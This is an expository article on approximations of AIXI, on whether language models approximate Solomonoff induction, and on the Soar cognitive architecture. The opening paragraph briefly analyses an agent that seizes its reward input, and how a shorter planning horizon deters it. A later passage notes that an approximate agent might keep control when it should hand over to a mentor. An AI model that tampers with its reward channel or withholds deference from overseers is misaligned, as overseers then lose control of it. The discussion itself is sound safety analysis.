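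A designer could also shorten the agent's horizon and make the channel harder to reach. In the example, an agent that plans only 50 steps ahead would get a reward of 45 by working honestly and 40 by taking over the input, so it would keep working. The shorter horizon would also prevent it from carrying out any honest plan that took more than 50 steps to produce a reward.

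## How AIXI is approximated

AIXI predicts with a mixture of every program and plans by working through every possible future, and no real computer can finish either task. Any practical approximation has to simplify both. Researchers have limited the length and running time of the programs, used a much smaller family of models in place of all programs, replaced planning with self-prediction, and trained neural networks to imitate the mixture.

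### AIXItl and the cost of trying every program

Hutter's own approximation, AIXItl, stays closest to AIXI. It tries every program of up to l bits and runs each one for at most t steps per decision. Each program reads the agent's history, proposes an action and estimates the reward that will follow. A program that overestimated its reward could be chosen over a better one, so AIXItl accepts only estimates that it can prove are not too high. It then takes the action with the highest accepted estimate. Veness, Ng and colleagues (2011), in *A Monte-Carlo AIXI Approximation*, call AIXItl the optimal time-bounded agent, but add that algorithms of this kind are generally impractical.

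There are about 2<sup>l</sup> programs to run, so each decision takes on the order of t · 2<sup>l</sup> steps. If l is 100, there are

2<sup>100</sup> ≈ 1.3 × 10<sup>30</sup> programs

A supercomputer that performs 10<sup>18</sup> operations a second would need about 40,000 years to carry out one operation of every 100-bit program. If each program needed 1,000 operations, the agent would take its first action after 40 million years. One hundred bits can store only 12 characters of ordinary text. Each extra bit doubles the time, so a computer a million times faster could handle programs only 20 bits longer in the same time.

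Sampling programs at random, which Pankov proposed in 2008, does not avoid the problem, since a particular 100-bit program comes up about once in 10<sup>30</sup> tries. Brute force works only in tiny worlds where very short programs are enough.

### MC-AIXI-CTW: a smaller family of models

Veness and colleagues built MC-AIXI-CTW, an agent that runs on an ordinary workstation, by giving up the mixture over all programs. The agent predicts with context tree weighting and plans with Monte Carlo tree search.

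Context tree weighting treats the agent's experience as a string of bits and predicts each bit from the ones just before it. The simplest model in the family has no memory and only counts. After a zeros and b ones, it gives the next bit this probability of being 1:

(b + ½) / (a + b + 1)

Adding a half to each count keeps the predicted probabilities from ever reaching 0 or 1. A model with one bit of memory keeps two sets of counts, one for bits that followed a 0 and one for bits that followed a 1.

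Suppose the string so far is 01010. The opening 0 serves only as context, which leaves 1, 0, 1, 0 to predict. The model without memory gives these four bits a probability of

1/2 × 1/4 × 1/2 × 3/8 = 3/128

The model with one bit of memory has seen two 1s after 0s and two 0s after 1s, so it gives them

(1/2 × 3/4) × (1/2 × 3/4) = 18/128

If both models start with equal weight, they now have weights of 1/7 and 6/7. The last bit was a 0, so the model with memory predicts a 1 with probability 5/6, while the other predicts it with probability 1/2. The mixture's prediction is

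1/7 × 1/2 + 6/7 × 5/6 = 11/14 ≈ 0.79

Longer memories repeat this choice. At each node of the tree, a model either stops and counts or looks one bit further back, and the algorithm averages the two options:

P<sub>node</sub> = ½ P<sub>count</sub> + ½ P<sub>node 0</sub> × P<sub>node 1</sub>

P<sub>count</sub> is the probability that simple counting gives to the bits seen at that node, and the other two terms come from the node's branches. With up to five bits of memory, the family contains 458,330 differently shaped trees. Updating each one separately would soon become too slow, but a new bit changes only the six nodes on one path through the tree. The result is still an exact Bayesian mixture, and it gives small trees more weight than large ones, just as Solomonoff's prior favours short programs. To use the method in an agent, Veness and colleagues add the agent's actions to the string without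 predicting them, and grow a separate tree for each bit of the percept.

Planning needs a shortcut too. In the hardest of the test problems, a version of the video game Pac-Man, the agent has four possible actions and an observation of 16 bits. Looking just four steps ahead would mean considering

(4 × 2<sup>16</sup>)<sup>4</sup> ≈ 4.7 × 10<sup>21</sup>

futures, even without counting the different rewards. Monte Carlo tree search samples a few hundred or a few thousand of them instead. In each sample, the agent imagines taking an action, and the context trees generate a random percept in reply. The search follows the part of the tree it has already explored, adds one new node, and then chooses random actions until it reaches the horizon. It adds up the imagined rewards and updates the average at every node along the path.

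The search should spend most of its samples on promising actions without ignoring the others. At each node it therefore picks the action with the highest value of

average reward + C √(ln T / T<sub>a</sub>)

The average is on a scale from 0 to 1, T is the number of visits to the node, T<sub>a</sub> is the number of times the search has tried action a there, and C sets how much the search explores. Suppose C is 1, and the search has tried one action 80 times with an average of 0.6 and another 20 times with an average of 0.5. Their scores are about 0.84 and 0.98, so it tries the second action next. With enough samples, the averages approach the values that a full search would find.

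### What MC-AIXI-CTW could learn

The agent was not given the rules of any of its test problems. The table lists how much experience and time it needed to reach near-optimal play on the eight smaller problems.

| Problem | Difficulty | Steps of experience | Seconds per decision | Average reward per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corridor of four cells | Every cell looks the same | 5,000 | 0.1 | 0.50 |
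| Cheese maze | Only nearby walls are visible | 2,500 | 0.5 | 1.28 |
| Tiger | Listening for the tiger is 85 per cent reliable | 25,000 | 10.6 | 1.12 |
| Extended tiger | The agent must also stand up before opening a door | 50,000 | 12.6 | 3.97 |
| 4 × 4 grid | Every cell looks the same | 25,000 | 0.3 | 0.24 |
| Noughts and crosses | 19,683 possible observations | 500,000 | 4.1 | 0.60 |
| Rock-paper-scissors | The opponent has a slight bias | 10,000 | 2.5 | 0.25 |
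| Kuhn poker | The opponent plays an unexploitable strategy | 5,000,000 | 0.1 | 0.06 |

The agent did at least as well as two other general learning algorithms on every problem. One program learning both a maze and a card game is impressive, but it learned slowly. It needed five million steps to learn Kuhn poker, which uses a deck of three cards. Most of the problems also required little planning. When Veness and colleagues replaced tree search with a much cruder planner, which averages the outcomes of random futures after each possible first action, the scores hardly changed except in the extended tiger problem, where the average reward fell from 3.97 to −0.97.

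This version of Pac-Man has about 10<sup>60</sup> possible states. The agent did not know the maze's layout. It could see only the adjoining walls and any food or ghosts in a straight line from it, and it could smell nearby food. After up to 250,000 steps, it had learned to avoid walls, find food and run from ghosts, but not to chase the ghosts after eating a power pill. It also sometimes behaved erratically in long empty corridors. Its score improved with more experience and more search. Nobody knows the best possible score, so it is unclear how far the agent fell short of it.

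The agent's settings help explain its limits. Each step of Pac-Man adds 26 bits to its history, and the context trees use only the last 96 bits, so the agent predicts from roughly the last four steps. It also plans only four steps ahead. As a result, it could not connect a dead end with a turn it took ten steps earlier.

### Why it did not scale

Veness and colleagues showed that the agent's predictions converge on the truth if the environment follows fixed rules and the next percept depends only on a limited number of recent steps. They also argued, less rigorously, that its behaviour becomes nearly optimal if it can recover from any mistake. Most real environments break at least one of these conditions. Even where the conditions hold, the number of counts the agent has to learn can grow with the number of distinct contexts. It can apply what it has learned in one situation to another only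 if their most recent bits match. In a black-and-white image 100 pixels wide, 96 bits cover less than one row. Veness and colleagues thought it unrealistic to expect the agent to handle real images or sound.

One improvement is to give the trees more informative inputs than raw bits. Veness and colleagues suggested using yes-or-no questions about the whole history, such as whether the agent has ever seen a key. Samuel Yang-Zhao, Tianyu Wang and Kee Siong Ng later approximated AIXI with logical descriptions of the agent's state. But someone still has to supply a language in which the useful descriptions are easy to find. Larger families of trees also exist, but predicting with them takes time that grows exponentially with the length of the memory.

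Another approach, feature reinforcement learning, compresses the history into a small number of states and then solves the simpler problem. Hutter proved that every environment has a compression that preserves nearly optimal behaviour, but the proof does not show how to learn it. *A Model-Free Universal AI* (Kim and Lee, 2026) points out that the results about learning such compressions do not cover control.

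Exploration is also difficult for MC-AIXI-CTW, because it can account for the benefit of trying an unfamiliar action only if that benefit arrives within its short planning horizon. Veness and colleagues therefore made it take random actions during training, but in a large environment, random actions are very unlikely to produce a long sequence of correct moves.

### Self-AIXI: predicting oneself instead of planning

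AIXI repeats its search through possible futures after every new observation. In *Self-Predictive Universal AI* (2023), Catt, Grau Moya and colleagues proposed that an agent could learn to predict its own behaviour and use the prediction in place of most of the search. Their agent, Self-AIXI, keeps AIXI's mixture of environments and adds a mixture of policies, which it updates by watching its own actions. For each available action, it estimates the reward it would get by taking that action now and then behaving as it predicts it will, and it takes the action with the highest estimate. Self-AIXI therefore looks for the best action only at the present step, whereas AIXI also does so at every future step it imagines.

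The two-button example from the previous section shows the difference. The left button pays 0.5, the right one always pays either 1, with probability 0.4, or nothing, and AIXI uses the first of its two presses to try the right one. Suppose Self-AIXI predicts that its second press will be the better one with probability p. Its two options are then worth

right first: 0.6 + 0.5p

left first: 0.9 + 0.1p

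If p is 1, exploring is worth 1.1 and pressing left is worth 1.0, the same values AIXI assigns. If p is 0.5, they are worth 0.85 and 0.95, so the agent presses left. It has no reason to give up reward for information that it does not expect to use. Self-AIXI explores as AIXI would only when p is above 0.75.

In a longer life, the agent makes choices that it estimates are at least as good as the behaviour it had predicted. The mixture of policies then learns from these slightly better actions, and the agent improves on them in turn. AlphaZero and MuZero, two game-playing systems from DeepMind, similarly train a network to predict the moves their search finds. Catt and colleagues say that engineers had adopted this technique for practical reasons, with little theory to explain when it leads to the best policy.

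Catt and colleagues prove that Self-AIXI's expected performance approaches AIXI's, assuming that the agent's shortfall does not grow too much when it considers actions it would not normally take. They conjecture that this assumption usually holds. Kim and Lee, following an observation by Wyeth, call some of the proof's assumptions unjustified. They repair the proof by having the agent act at random with a small probability, so that it keeps gathering evidence about all its options. The modified agent eventually performs within a chosen margin of the best policy.

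Self-AIXI is no easier to compute than AIXI if its mixtures contain every program. Catt and colleagues tested a practical version using context trees, which beat a comparable approximation of AIXI in three environments and tied with it in two. This suggests that self-prediction can save computation, though the tests do not show whether it helps in environments that context trees cannot model.

### AIQI: predicting returns instead of environments

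Kim and Lee's agent, AIQI, also does not model the environment. It predicts only the return, the total discounted reward over the next H steps. Before each decision, it predicts the return for each action and usually takes the action with the highest predicted return. With a small probability τ, it acts at random.

To learn this, AIQI records past returns in its history, after the actions that led to them. Suppose each reward counts half as much as the one before, H is 3, and the next three rewards are 1, 0 and 1. The return, scaled to lie between 0 and 1, is

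0.5 × (1 + 0 + 0.25) = 0.625

AIQI rounds this down to the nearest of M levels, so with ten levels it records 0.6. The latest returns are always missing because some of their rewards have not arrived. AIQI therefore uses N predictors, with N at least as large as H, and each one records a return only once every N steps. When a predictor makes its next prediction, all the earlier returns in its own record are complete.

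Kim and Lee prove that AIQI eventually performs within a chosen margin ε of the best policy and continues to do so. If ε is 0.1 and each reward counts 99 per cent as much as the one before, their theorem requires a horizon of 917 steps, at least 1,307 predictors and at least 10,000 levels of return, and the agent may act at random no more than once in 10,000 steps. The proof gives no upper limit on how long the agent takes to reach the margin.

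The proof's main assumption is that the predictors' hypotheses include the true probabilities of the returns. Those probabilities depend on AIQI's own behaviour, which depends on its predictors, so AIQI must be able to model itself. Kim and Lee meet this condition with a reflective oracle, the same imaginary device that other researchers use to include AIXI in its own set of environments. The guarantee therefore does not apply to a version that a real computer could run.

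AIQI is also worse than AIXI at learning from another agent's experience. If it studies the records of a clumsy driver, it learns how well each first move turns out when the clumsy driver makes the later ones, which may be a poor guide to what a good driver should do. AIXI would use the same records to learn how the car and the road behave, and could then plan a better route itself. Kim and Lee prove that in some cases a policy can become optimal by learning from another agent's records, but AIQI does not come close to optimal.

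### Training a network to imitate the mixture

Self-AIXI and AIQI shift most of an agent's work to prediction, so a very good general predictor would help with both. In 2024, Jordi Grau-Moya and his colleagues tried to make one by training neural networks on the output of random programs, which they ran on simulated universal computers with limits on program length and running time. Li and Teng (2026) explain why this should work in *Approximate Solomonoff Induction*. When the training sequences come from many sources, the predictor with the lowest average penalty is the Bayesian mixture of those sources, weighted by how often each one appears.

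Suppose a training set mixes the three hypotheses from the previous section, so that four sevenths of the strings contain only 1s, two sevenths come from a fair coin and one seventh alternate between 1 and 0. Among the strings that begin with 10, five in six continue with a 1, so a network that minimises its penalty must predict a 1 with probability 5/6. This matches the Bayesian calculation, although nobody has to program Bayes's rule into the network. After training, the network's weights stay fixed, and it adapts to each new sequence through its internal activity as it reads.

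When random programs generate the training data, short programs appear most often, so the ideal network would approach Solomonoff's predictor as engineers relaxed the limits on length and running time. The computationally intensive search happens once, during training. But the network has to be large enough to represent the mixture, and the training procedure has to find the right weights. Li and Teng stress that real training reaches the ideal only approximately.

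### Do language models approximate Solomonoff induction?

Language models minimise the same penalty, but on text written mostly by people. Cole Wyeth of AIXI Labs, an AI safety organisation, says they are the best approximation of AIXI known. Young and Witbrock propose treating transformers, the networks behind most language models, as limited versions of Solomonoff's predictor. Wan and Mei go further and argue that ordinary language-model training computes an approximation to Solomonoff's prior.

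Zenil, Uthamacumaran and Ozelim (2026), in *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators*, reject this. Any predictor can serve as a compressor, because its penalty is the number of bits needed to encode the data. A statistical compressor exploits symbol frequencies and patterns, while a Solomonoff-style one searches for a program that generates the data. The digits of π, for example, appear statistically random, but a short program can produce them all. Zenil and colleagues argue that training on the next token only makes a network match the probabilities in its data. The objective does not require the network to weight explanations by the length of their programs, and more computing power does not change the objective. They also note that a later version of Wan and Mei's argument assumes that the prior they construct is already close to Solomonoff's,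 which is much of what is in dispute.

Zenil and colleagues also tested 26 versions of language models, with 0.8 to 35 billion parameters, on digit sequences from a set of about 178,000 programs. They compared each model with the simple counting rule that context tree weighting uses. A Bayesian mixture that gives this rule a weight of 0.1 can never fall more than

log<sub>2</sub>(1/0.1) ≈ 3.32 bits

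behind it. After 24 symbols, the best language model was 4.5 bits behind, the median was 36.5 and the worst was 128. Over 256 symbols, the three best settled at 7 to 13 bits behind, while others kept losing ground.

These are poor results for such simple sequences, but they do not settle the question. Solomonoff's predictor could give the counting rule a weight of 2<sup>−200</sup> instead of 0.1, and it could then fall 200 bits behind and still be a perfect Bayesian mixture. Zenil and colleagues acknowledge that the three best models behaved like mixtures that give the rule a weight smaller than 0.1. The models also put some probability on symbols that could not occur in the sequences, which may reflect their training on ordinary text more than their ability to find patterns. The largest model in the test was probably much smaller than the leading systems of 2026. Zenil and colleagues do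 not describe systems such as Fable and Astra as purely statistical, because they think these now combine networks with explicit programs and rules.

Wyeth and his critics could both be right. A language model may be a bad approximation of Solomonoff's predictor and still be the best one built so far, since MC-AIXI-CTW could not understand a sentence. AIXI also has to choose actions, which takes more than good prediction. Wyeth's own work with Hutter on joint AIXI showed that an agent that learns to predict actions and percepts together can lose guarantees that AIXI has. A language model trained on whole conversations learns in much the same way.

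### What a small average error can hide

Even if a language model is close to an ideal mixture, the distance that remains could matter. Li and Teng consider any predictor whose average penalty, over complete training sequences, is at most η bits above the ideal. They measure its error in one particular environment by squaring the difference between the predicted and true probabilities and adding up the squares over time. If the environment has a weight of w in the mixture, the expected total is at most about

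1.1 × (log<sub>2</sub>(1/w) + η/w)

The ideal predictor's error is limited by the logarithm alone. The table shows the two terms when η is only 0.001 bits.

| Weight of the environment | log<sub>2</sub>(1/w) | η/w |
|---|---|---|
| 2<sup>−10</sup> | 10 | About 1 |
| 2<sup>−20</sup> | 20 | About 1,000 |
| 2<sup>−30</sup> | 30 | About 1.1 million |

The approximation loses almost no performance in common environments, but its guarantee becomes nearly useless in rare ones. An environment is rare under Solomonoff's prior if its shortest program is long, and each extra bit of program length doubles the second term.

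Li and Teng prove that no better general guarantee is possible by constructing a flawed predictor. They take an environment that always produces the same sequence, and choose an opening stretch of it with a low probability under the mixture, say 2<sup>−20</sup>. The flawed predictor matches the ideal predictor everywhere except after this opening, where it guesses at random for 1,048 steps. This adds less than 0.001 bits to its average penalty, because the opening hardly ever occurs in training. But the chosen environment always produces the opening, so there the predictor guesses at random for all 1,048 steps.

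The flaw matters little on average. An environment's extra error can be as large as η/w, but its share of the average is only w, so the average extra error stays proportional to η. Li and Teng suggest that this helps explain why language models do well on benchmarks and still fail badly on unusual tasks. This is plausible, but the theorem only describes what an approximate predictor could do and doesn't establish how trained networks behave. Nobody knows how close any language model is to an ideal mixture, or what weight the mixture would give to a particular task.

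An agent's error can be larger than a passive predictor's, because the agent's choices determine which predictions it relies on. Suwandi (2026) extends the analysis to agents in *Approximate Universal Prediction under Interaction*. Suppose the training data contain presses of the right-hand button in only one episode out of 100, and the finished agent always presses it. The agent then relies on predictions about the button's effects 100 times as often as training checked them. Suwandi calls this ratio κ and proves that in some environments the extra error grows in proportion to κη/w. If κ is 100, η is 0.001 and w is 2<sup>−20</sup>, then κη/w is about 100,000, compared with 1,000 for a passive predictor.

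The two kinds of rarity do not always multiply. If the agent has seen nothing that distinguishes the rare environment from the others, it predicts as it would in a common one, and only κ matters. The full penalty arises after the agent has evidence that its environment is rare.

A planner also tends to find its model's mistakes. If the model overestimates the reward from an action that was rare in training, planning makes the agent more likely to take it. Training places no limit at all on predictions about actions that the data never include. Suwandi therefore limits the damage in terms of how often the agent enters poorly covered territory. If rewards over an episode add up to between 0 and 1, the error in a policy's estimated value is at most

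δ + √(cη ln 2 / 2)

Here δ is the probability that the policy reaches a situation more than c times as common under the policy as in training. With δ at 0.05, c at 100 and η at 0.001, the error is at most about 0.24. An error that large could easily reverse a choice between two good plans. Reducing η to a quarter would halve the part of the bound that depends on η but leave δ unchanged.

Some proposals for safe agents depend on such estimates. In one design, the agent hands control to a mentor when its predicted reward is too low, so an agent with an optimistic model might keep control when it should hand over. Suwandi derives a more cautious threshold at which an approximate agent always hands over when the ideal one would, though it also hands over unnecessarily at times.

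### Describing, building and improving language models

People who connect AIXI with language models may be claiming that the theory describes the models, that it helped people build them, or that it shows how to improve them. The evidence for each claim is different.

The theory and the training objective share the same ideal. A perfect predictor of sequences from many sources would provably be a Bayesian mixture. It is an empirical question whether real language models come close to this and whether their mixture favours short programs, and the digit tests are only an early attempt to find out. A model could also approximate a mixture over human text very well without being anything like a universal predictor, since human text is a very particular collection of sources.

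There is little evidence that the theory helped researchers build language models. Most of the theoretical work in this section came after the systems it is meant to explain. Grau-Moya and his colleagues published their experiments in 2024, when language models were already in wide use, and the analysis of approximate predictors is from October 2026. Researchers may still have brought ideas from the theory to later systems. David Silver, for instance, worked on MC-AIXI-CTW before AlphaZero.

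Some specific proposals for improving language models draw on the theory. Li and Teng show that if no task is more than C times as common in use as in training, the error is at most proportional to log C + Cη. Developers could therefore reduce the risk of failure on an important but rare task by adding examples of it, as many already do by fine-tuning. Grau-Moya and his colleagues make the less familiar suggestion of mixing the output of random programs into the training text. Li and Teng's theorem gives a reason to expect this to help with some kinds of task, but a developer would have to train otherwise identical models with and without the extra data to find out whether it does.

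## The case for cognitive architectures, and how Soar works

A person can play chess, follow a recipe, add up a bill and learn a new card game with the same brain. Newell and Laird infer that a mind has a part that stays fixed from task to task and a changeable part made up of goals and knowledge. If they are right, researchers need to find and build the fixed part only once. They can then make the machine more general by adding knowledge or letting it learn more for itself.

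A computer similarly consists of a machine and the programs it runs. *You can't play 20 questions with nature and win* (Newell, 1973) compared the search for the mind's control system to working out a computer's machine language from only the output of its programs.

The comparison also exposes a weakness in the argument, because any general-purpose programming language can express a program for every task a computer can do. Running many tasks on one system is therefore weak evidence of intelligence. A cognitive architecture has to do work that programmers would otherwise repeat for each task. Laird, Newell and Rosenbloom (1987) claimed in *SOAR* that their architecture did this. It created its own subgoals when it lacked knowledge, and it learned from experience in the same way on every task. Programmers also didn't have to write a separate program for each standard search method, such as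 always taking the step that looks best, because these methods arose from the agent's knowledge of the task.

People's versatility doesn't show what the fixed part looks like either, because a network of neurons with a single learning rule would also stay the same from task to task. Newell and Laird hypothesized that they could describe the fixed part as symbols, rules and memories.

### Why separate results may not add up

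Newell's 1973 essay was a commentary on new papers by leading experimental psychologists. He admired each paper but could not see how they would combine into a theory of the mind. He listed 59 phenomena that psychologists had discovered and 24 either-or questions they were trying to settle, such as whether the mind processes items one at a time or all at once. He then imagined thirty more years of equally good work, which would add another hundred or so phenomena and forty questions. Judging by the past, he expected unsettled questions to pile up.

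In one example, people hear three items in the left ear and three in the right at the same time. They find it easier to report all the items from one ear and then all those from the other than to report them in pairs. Donald Broadbent had attributed this to the time it takes to switch attention between ears. After hundreds of papers on the subject, a 1972 study proposed instead that the items fade from memory with time. Newell was confident that this would not settle the matter either.

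He blamed the trouble partly on people's flexibility. Someone multiplying 17 by 638 in their head can split up either number, and an experimenter who averages the times for both methods may find a pattern that fits neither. To predict which method a person will use, a theory needs the person's goal, the structure of the task and the fixed structure of the mind. The mind's fixed structure includes what Newell called the control structure, which determines the next mental operation. Psychologists were studying the operations but not the control structure, so someone could always explain an old result by inventing another method.

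Newell suggested writing programs that carried out a whole experimental task, or studying one complex activity, such as chess, in full. He also suggested building a single program that could take instructions for many different tasks and perform them all, which is close to what Soar became. Production rules were the only model of human control he knew of.

His complaint was about psychology, and he thought AI was in better shape because new programs kept doing everything their predecessors did and more. But separate programs have a similar problem. A chess program and a translation program on the same computer cannot explain a chess move in French unless someone writes software to connect them. Joshi and Ustun (2023), in *Augmenting Cognitive Architectures with Large Language Models*, trace work on cognitive architectures to the premise that people cope with varied environments because the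 mind combines many sources of knowledge on demand.

Laird gives an example of such a combination. A Soar agent is told to imagine the word "WOW", turn it upside down, and say when it last saw the sister of the person the new word refers to. The agent uses its rules to interpret the instructions, forms an image of the word, rotates it and reads "MOM". It then looks up its mother's sister among its stored facts and searches its record of past experiences for their last meeting. Each step depends on the one before, so separate programs for language, imagery and memory would need something to coordinate them.

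### Rules, operators and the decision cycle

A small puzzle shows how Soar's parts work together. In *water-jug*, Laird (2005) gives the agent a five-gallon jug, a three-gallon jug and a well with unlimited water. The agent must end up with exactly one gallon in the three-gallon jug. It can fill a jug, empty it, or pour from one jug into the other until the first is empty or the second is full. Its working memory records each jug's capacity and current contents.

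In many older rule-based systems, the program picks one matching rule at a time and carries it out, so each rule has to combine the reasons for an action with the action itself. In Soar, all the matching rules fire in parallel, and the agent chooses between operators instead. An operator is something the agent can do in the world, such as filling a jug, or in its own memory, such as adding two numbers. Separate rules propose an operator, evaluate it and apply it. Programmers can therefore add a reason to avoid an operator without rewriting the rules that propose or apply it.

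Soar repeats the same cycle for every decision.

| Phase | What Soar does | In the puzzle |
|---|---|---|
| Input | Adds perceptions and retrieved facts to working memory | Both jugs are empty |
| Proposal and evaluation | Fires matching rules until there are no more changes | Rules propose filling either jug |
| Selection | Compares the preferences and picks an operator | The agent chooses to fill the small jug |
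| Application | Fires the rules that carry out the operator | The small jug now holds three gallons |
| Output | Sends any commands to the body or the other memories | A robot would start filling a real jug |

A preference can mark an operator as better than another, as the best or worst possible, or as one to reject. It can also be a number that estimates future reward. Soar withdraws a proposal or preference as soon as its rule stops matching, so a robot's proposal to move forward disappears when something blocks its path. But the changes an operator makes stay in working memory until another operator alters them.

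Laird estimates that an agent needs to complete a cycle in about 50 milliseconds to keep up with events. He says Soar does this even with millions of items in its long-term memories.

### When the agent does not know what to do

The cycle reaches what Soar calls an impasse when the agent's rules do not determine what to do next. The rules may propose no operator, or propose several without enough information to choose between them. The agent may also select an operator, such as cleaning a room, that no rule can carry out directly.

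When an impasse arises, Soar creates a substate, a separate part of working memory where the agent can work on the problem using its usual rules and decision cycle. There it can plan, search its memories or ask a person for help. If it gets stuck again, Soar creates another substate below the first. For example, an agent cleaning a room can select simpler operators for finding and fetching objects, then break those down until it reaches movements that its rules can carry out.

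An agent can still react to the world while it is in a substate. Suppose a robot is trying to decide which of several blocks to move, and someone takes away all but one. The rules that proposed moving the other blocks stop matching, so only one choice remains, and Soar deletes the substate it was using to decide.

### From an impasse to a learned rule

Suppose the water-jug agent has rules for proposing and applying operators but none for choosing between them. At the start, its rules propose filling the large jug and filling the small one, so it reaches an impasse. Soar's *Part V*, a tutorial on planning and learning, provides general rules for this situation. They copy the current state into a substate, apply one of the operators to the copy and evaluate the result. An operator that reaches the goal gets a preference marking it as best. One that returns to an earlier state on the same path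 counts as a failure, which keeps the agent from looping. If the result is neither a success nor a failure, the agent looks further ahead, usually through more impasses and substates.

Say the agent has imagined filling the small jug, pouring it into the large one and filling the small one again. Each jug now holds three gallons, and four operators are possible.

| Operator | Gallons in large jug | Gallons in small jug | Evaluation |
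|---|---|---|---|
| Fill the large jug | 5 | 3 | Unknown without looking further ahead |
| Empty the large jug | 0 | 3 | Failure, because it repeats an earlier state |
| Empty the small jug | 3 | 0 | Failure, because it repeats an earlier state |
| Pour the small jug into the large one | 5 | 1 | Success |

Once the agent has tried pouring, the impasse is over. Soar then uses chunking to turn the result into a new rule, by tracing the result back through the rules that produced it. The agent recognised success because the goal was one gallon in the small jug and the imagined small jug contained one gallon. That gallon was left over from three after two had filled the large jug, and Soar had copied those starting amounts from the state where the impasse arose. Whatever already existed before the substate becomes a condition of the new rule, and the steps in between drop out. In plain English,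 the rule is roughly:

*If the goal is one gallon in the three-gallon jug, that jug is full, the five-gallon jug holds three gallons, and pouring the small jug into the large one is possible, then pouring is best.*

As the agent works back up to the first impasse, it learns similar rules for the earlier choices. On a second attempt, these rules fire during the proposal and evaluation phase, and the agent fills, pours, fills and pours in four decisions without creating a substate. Without chunking, it would lose what it had found when each substate ended and have to search again for the later steps.

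The rule above applies whenever each jug contains three gallons and the goal is the same, however the agent got there, so the agent has not just memorised a fixed list of actions. Chunking can also produce rules that propose or apply operators, depending on the kind of impasse the agent resolved.

Chunking can make mistakes permanent, as the Soar tutorial shows with another puzzle. Three missionaries and three cannibals have to cross a river by boat, and the cannibals must never outnumber the missionaries on either bank. Suppose two of each are on the right bank with the boat. If one missionary leaves alone, the other faces two cannibals, so the agent learns to reject moving one missionary. But the learned rule does not check whether a cannibal is leaving too. It therefore also rejects sending one of each, which the solution requires, and the agent can get stuck. The tutorial has the programmer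 fix this by rewriting the rule that moves the boat so that it also checks how many kinds of passenger are on board.

Chunking can also cause problems when the agent relies on a rough heuristic. Preferring states with more people on the far bank helps the agent find a solution much faster without chunking, but makes its performance worse with chunking, because some of the rules it learns preserve bad guidance. Laird describes a newer version of chunking whose rules are correct relative to the reasoning in the substate and do not overgeneralise from it. This should prevent many learning errors, but if the original reasoning was wrong, the new rule will be wrong too.

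### Learning from reward and remembering

Chunking learns from the agent's reasoning, whereas reinforcement learning uses the results of its actions. Some Soar rules give an operator a numerical preference, an estimate of the reward that will follow if the agent selects it. After the agent applies the operator, Soar adjusts the estimate. In a standard version of the method, the adjustment is

new estimate = old estimate + α × (reward + γ × next estimate − old estimate)

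Here α is the learning rate, γ is the discount on later rewards, and the next estimate is the value of the operator that the agent selects next. Suppose α is 0.1, γ is 0.9, and a robot's estimate for moving forward is 0.4. It moves and receives no reward yet, but its next operator has an estimated value of 1. The new estimate is

0.4 + 0.1 × (0 + 0.9 × 1 − 0.4) = 0.45

Soar uses these numbers only when other preferences do not settle the choice, so programmers can include a rule that always rejects movements that would cause a collision and let the robot learn which of the safe movements is fastest. But Soar does not use chunking on a substate in which numerical preferences determined the decisions, because those decisions are partly random and might differ next time.

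Production rules hold the agent's skills. Soar keeps facts in a separate semantic memory, partly because matching rules against working memory becomes much slower as working memory grows. To retrieve a fact, the agent supplies a partial description, such as "a room with a bin", and Soar returns the best match. It favours facts that the agent has used recently or often, and those linked to what is in working memory. An agent in a canoe is therefore more likely to retrieve the riverside meaning of "bank" than the financial one.

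One Soar model uses this memory to solve puzzles in which the solver must find a word linked to three others, such as "cheese" for "swiss", "cake" and "cottage". In the best version, the difficulty of the problems for the model accounted for 98 per cent of the variation in their difficulty for people. The model relied on large existing collections of word associations. Soar does not learn facts automatically, so an agent can build its own collection only if it has rules for deciding what to store.

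Episodic memory automatically records the agent's experiences, storing a snapshot of the main contents of working memory after every decision. The agent can search for a matching snapshot and replay what happened before or after it. A robot can use this to recall where it last saw an object, or to learn what its earlier actions did.

Soar also has a spatial-visual system, because symbols are a clumsy way to work out whether a moving arm will hit a cup. The system stores images and three-dimensional shapes. The agent can use it to rotate an object or simulate a movement, and receives the result as symbols, such as a report that two objects have collided. The agent can also keep track of an object that its arm is hiding from the camera.

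### What Soar agents have done

By 1987, Laird and colleagues had run Soar on most of the standard small problems in AI, including noughts and crosses and the Tower of Hanoi. They also reproduced about 25 per cent of the functions of R1, an industrial program with 3,300 rules that configured computers for the Digital Equipment Corporation. They deliberately gave Soar the same knowledge as R1, which made this a good test of whether Soar could use an expert's knowledge, but not of whether it could acquire it.

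Researchers developed TacAir-Soar between 1992 and 1997 to simulate military pilots in training exercises. It had more than 8,000 rules, and in 2022 Laird still called it and its helicopter counterpart the largest Soar systems ever built. The simulated pilots flew their missions autonomously, communicated in standard military language and could accept new orders in flight. Their biggest test was a 1997 training exercise called Synthetic Theater of War. According to SoarTech, a company that develops Soar systems, TacAir-Soar flew all the US fixed-wing aircraft in the exercise for 48 hours without a break.

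Laird says that it and the helicopter system performed all US tactical air missions, while *Automated Intelligent Pilots for Combat Flight Simulation* claims only most of the missions that the US military flies in fixed-wing aircraft. Either way, the range is impressive for an agent that had to plan, coordinate with others and react in real time. However, the agent did not have to interpret the sights and sounds of a real cockpit, and its rules did not give it the knowledge to do a different job.

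Rosie, which has been in development since 2011, is better evidence of generality because people can teach it new tasks in English. It has learned more than 60 games and puzzles, including noughts and crosses, sudoku and versions of solitaire. For each one, an instructor explains the goal, the legal moves, the ways to fail and any special terms, such as "captured". In robots and simulations, Rosie has also learned to make deliveries, and to patrol a building and raise an alarm if it finds a fire. Its designers want it to generalise from a single lesson.

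By contrast, the AIXI approximation MC-AIXI-CTW had to learn noughts and crosses from 500,000 steps of experience. Rosie can start from one explanation because its designers had already given it knowledge of language, objects and actions. The comparison is loose, since learning the rules of a game differs from learning to play it well, but it shows that prior knowledge can replace a lot of experience.

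Rosie also depends on its teacher. It understands only restricted English, and Laird says it makes little progress without close human guidance. In particular, it cannot form new abstract concepts or operators on its own.

### Costs that grow with use

The more an agent learns, the more it has to store and search, so even correct new rules can slow it down. Suppose a learned rule has three conditions, each of which could match any object in working memory. With ten objects, Soar may have to consider up to 1,000 combinations, and with 100 objects up to a million. Researchers call a learned rule that is very slow to match an expensive chunk. In the worst case, matching it can take longer than the reasoning it was meant to save. Laird reports that the analysis needed to create a chunk adds very little overhead, and that in tests the improvement in performance far outweighed the added computation.

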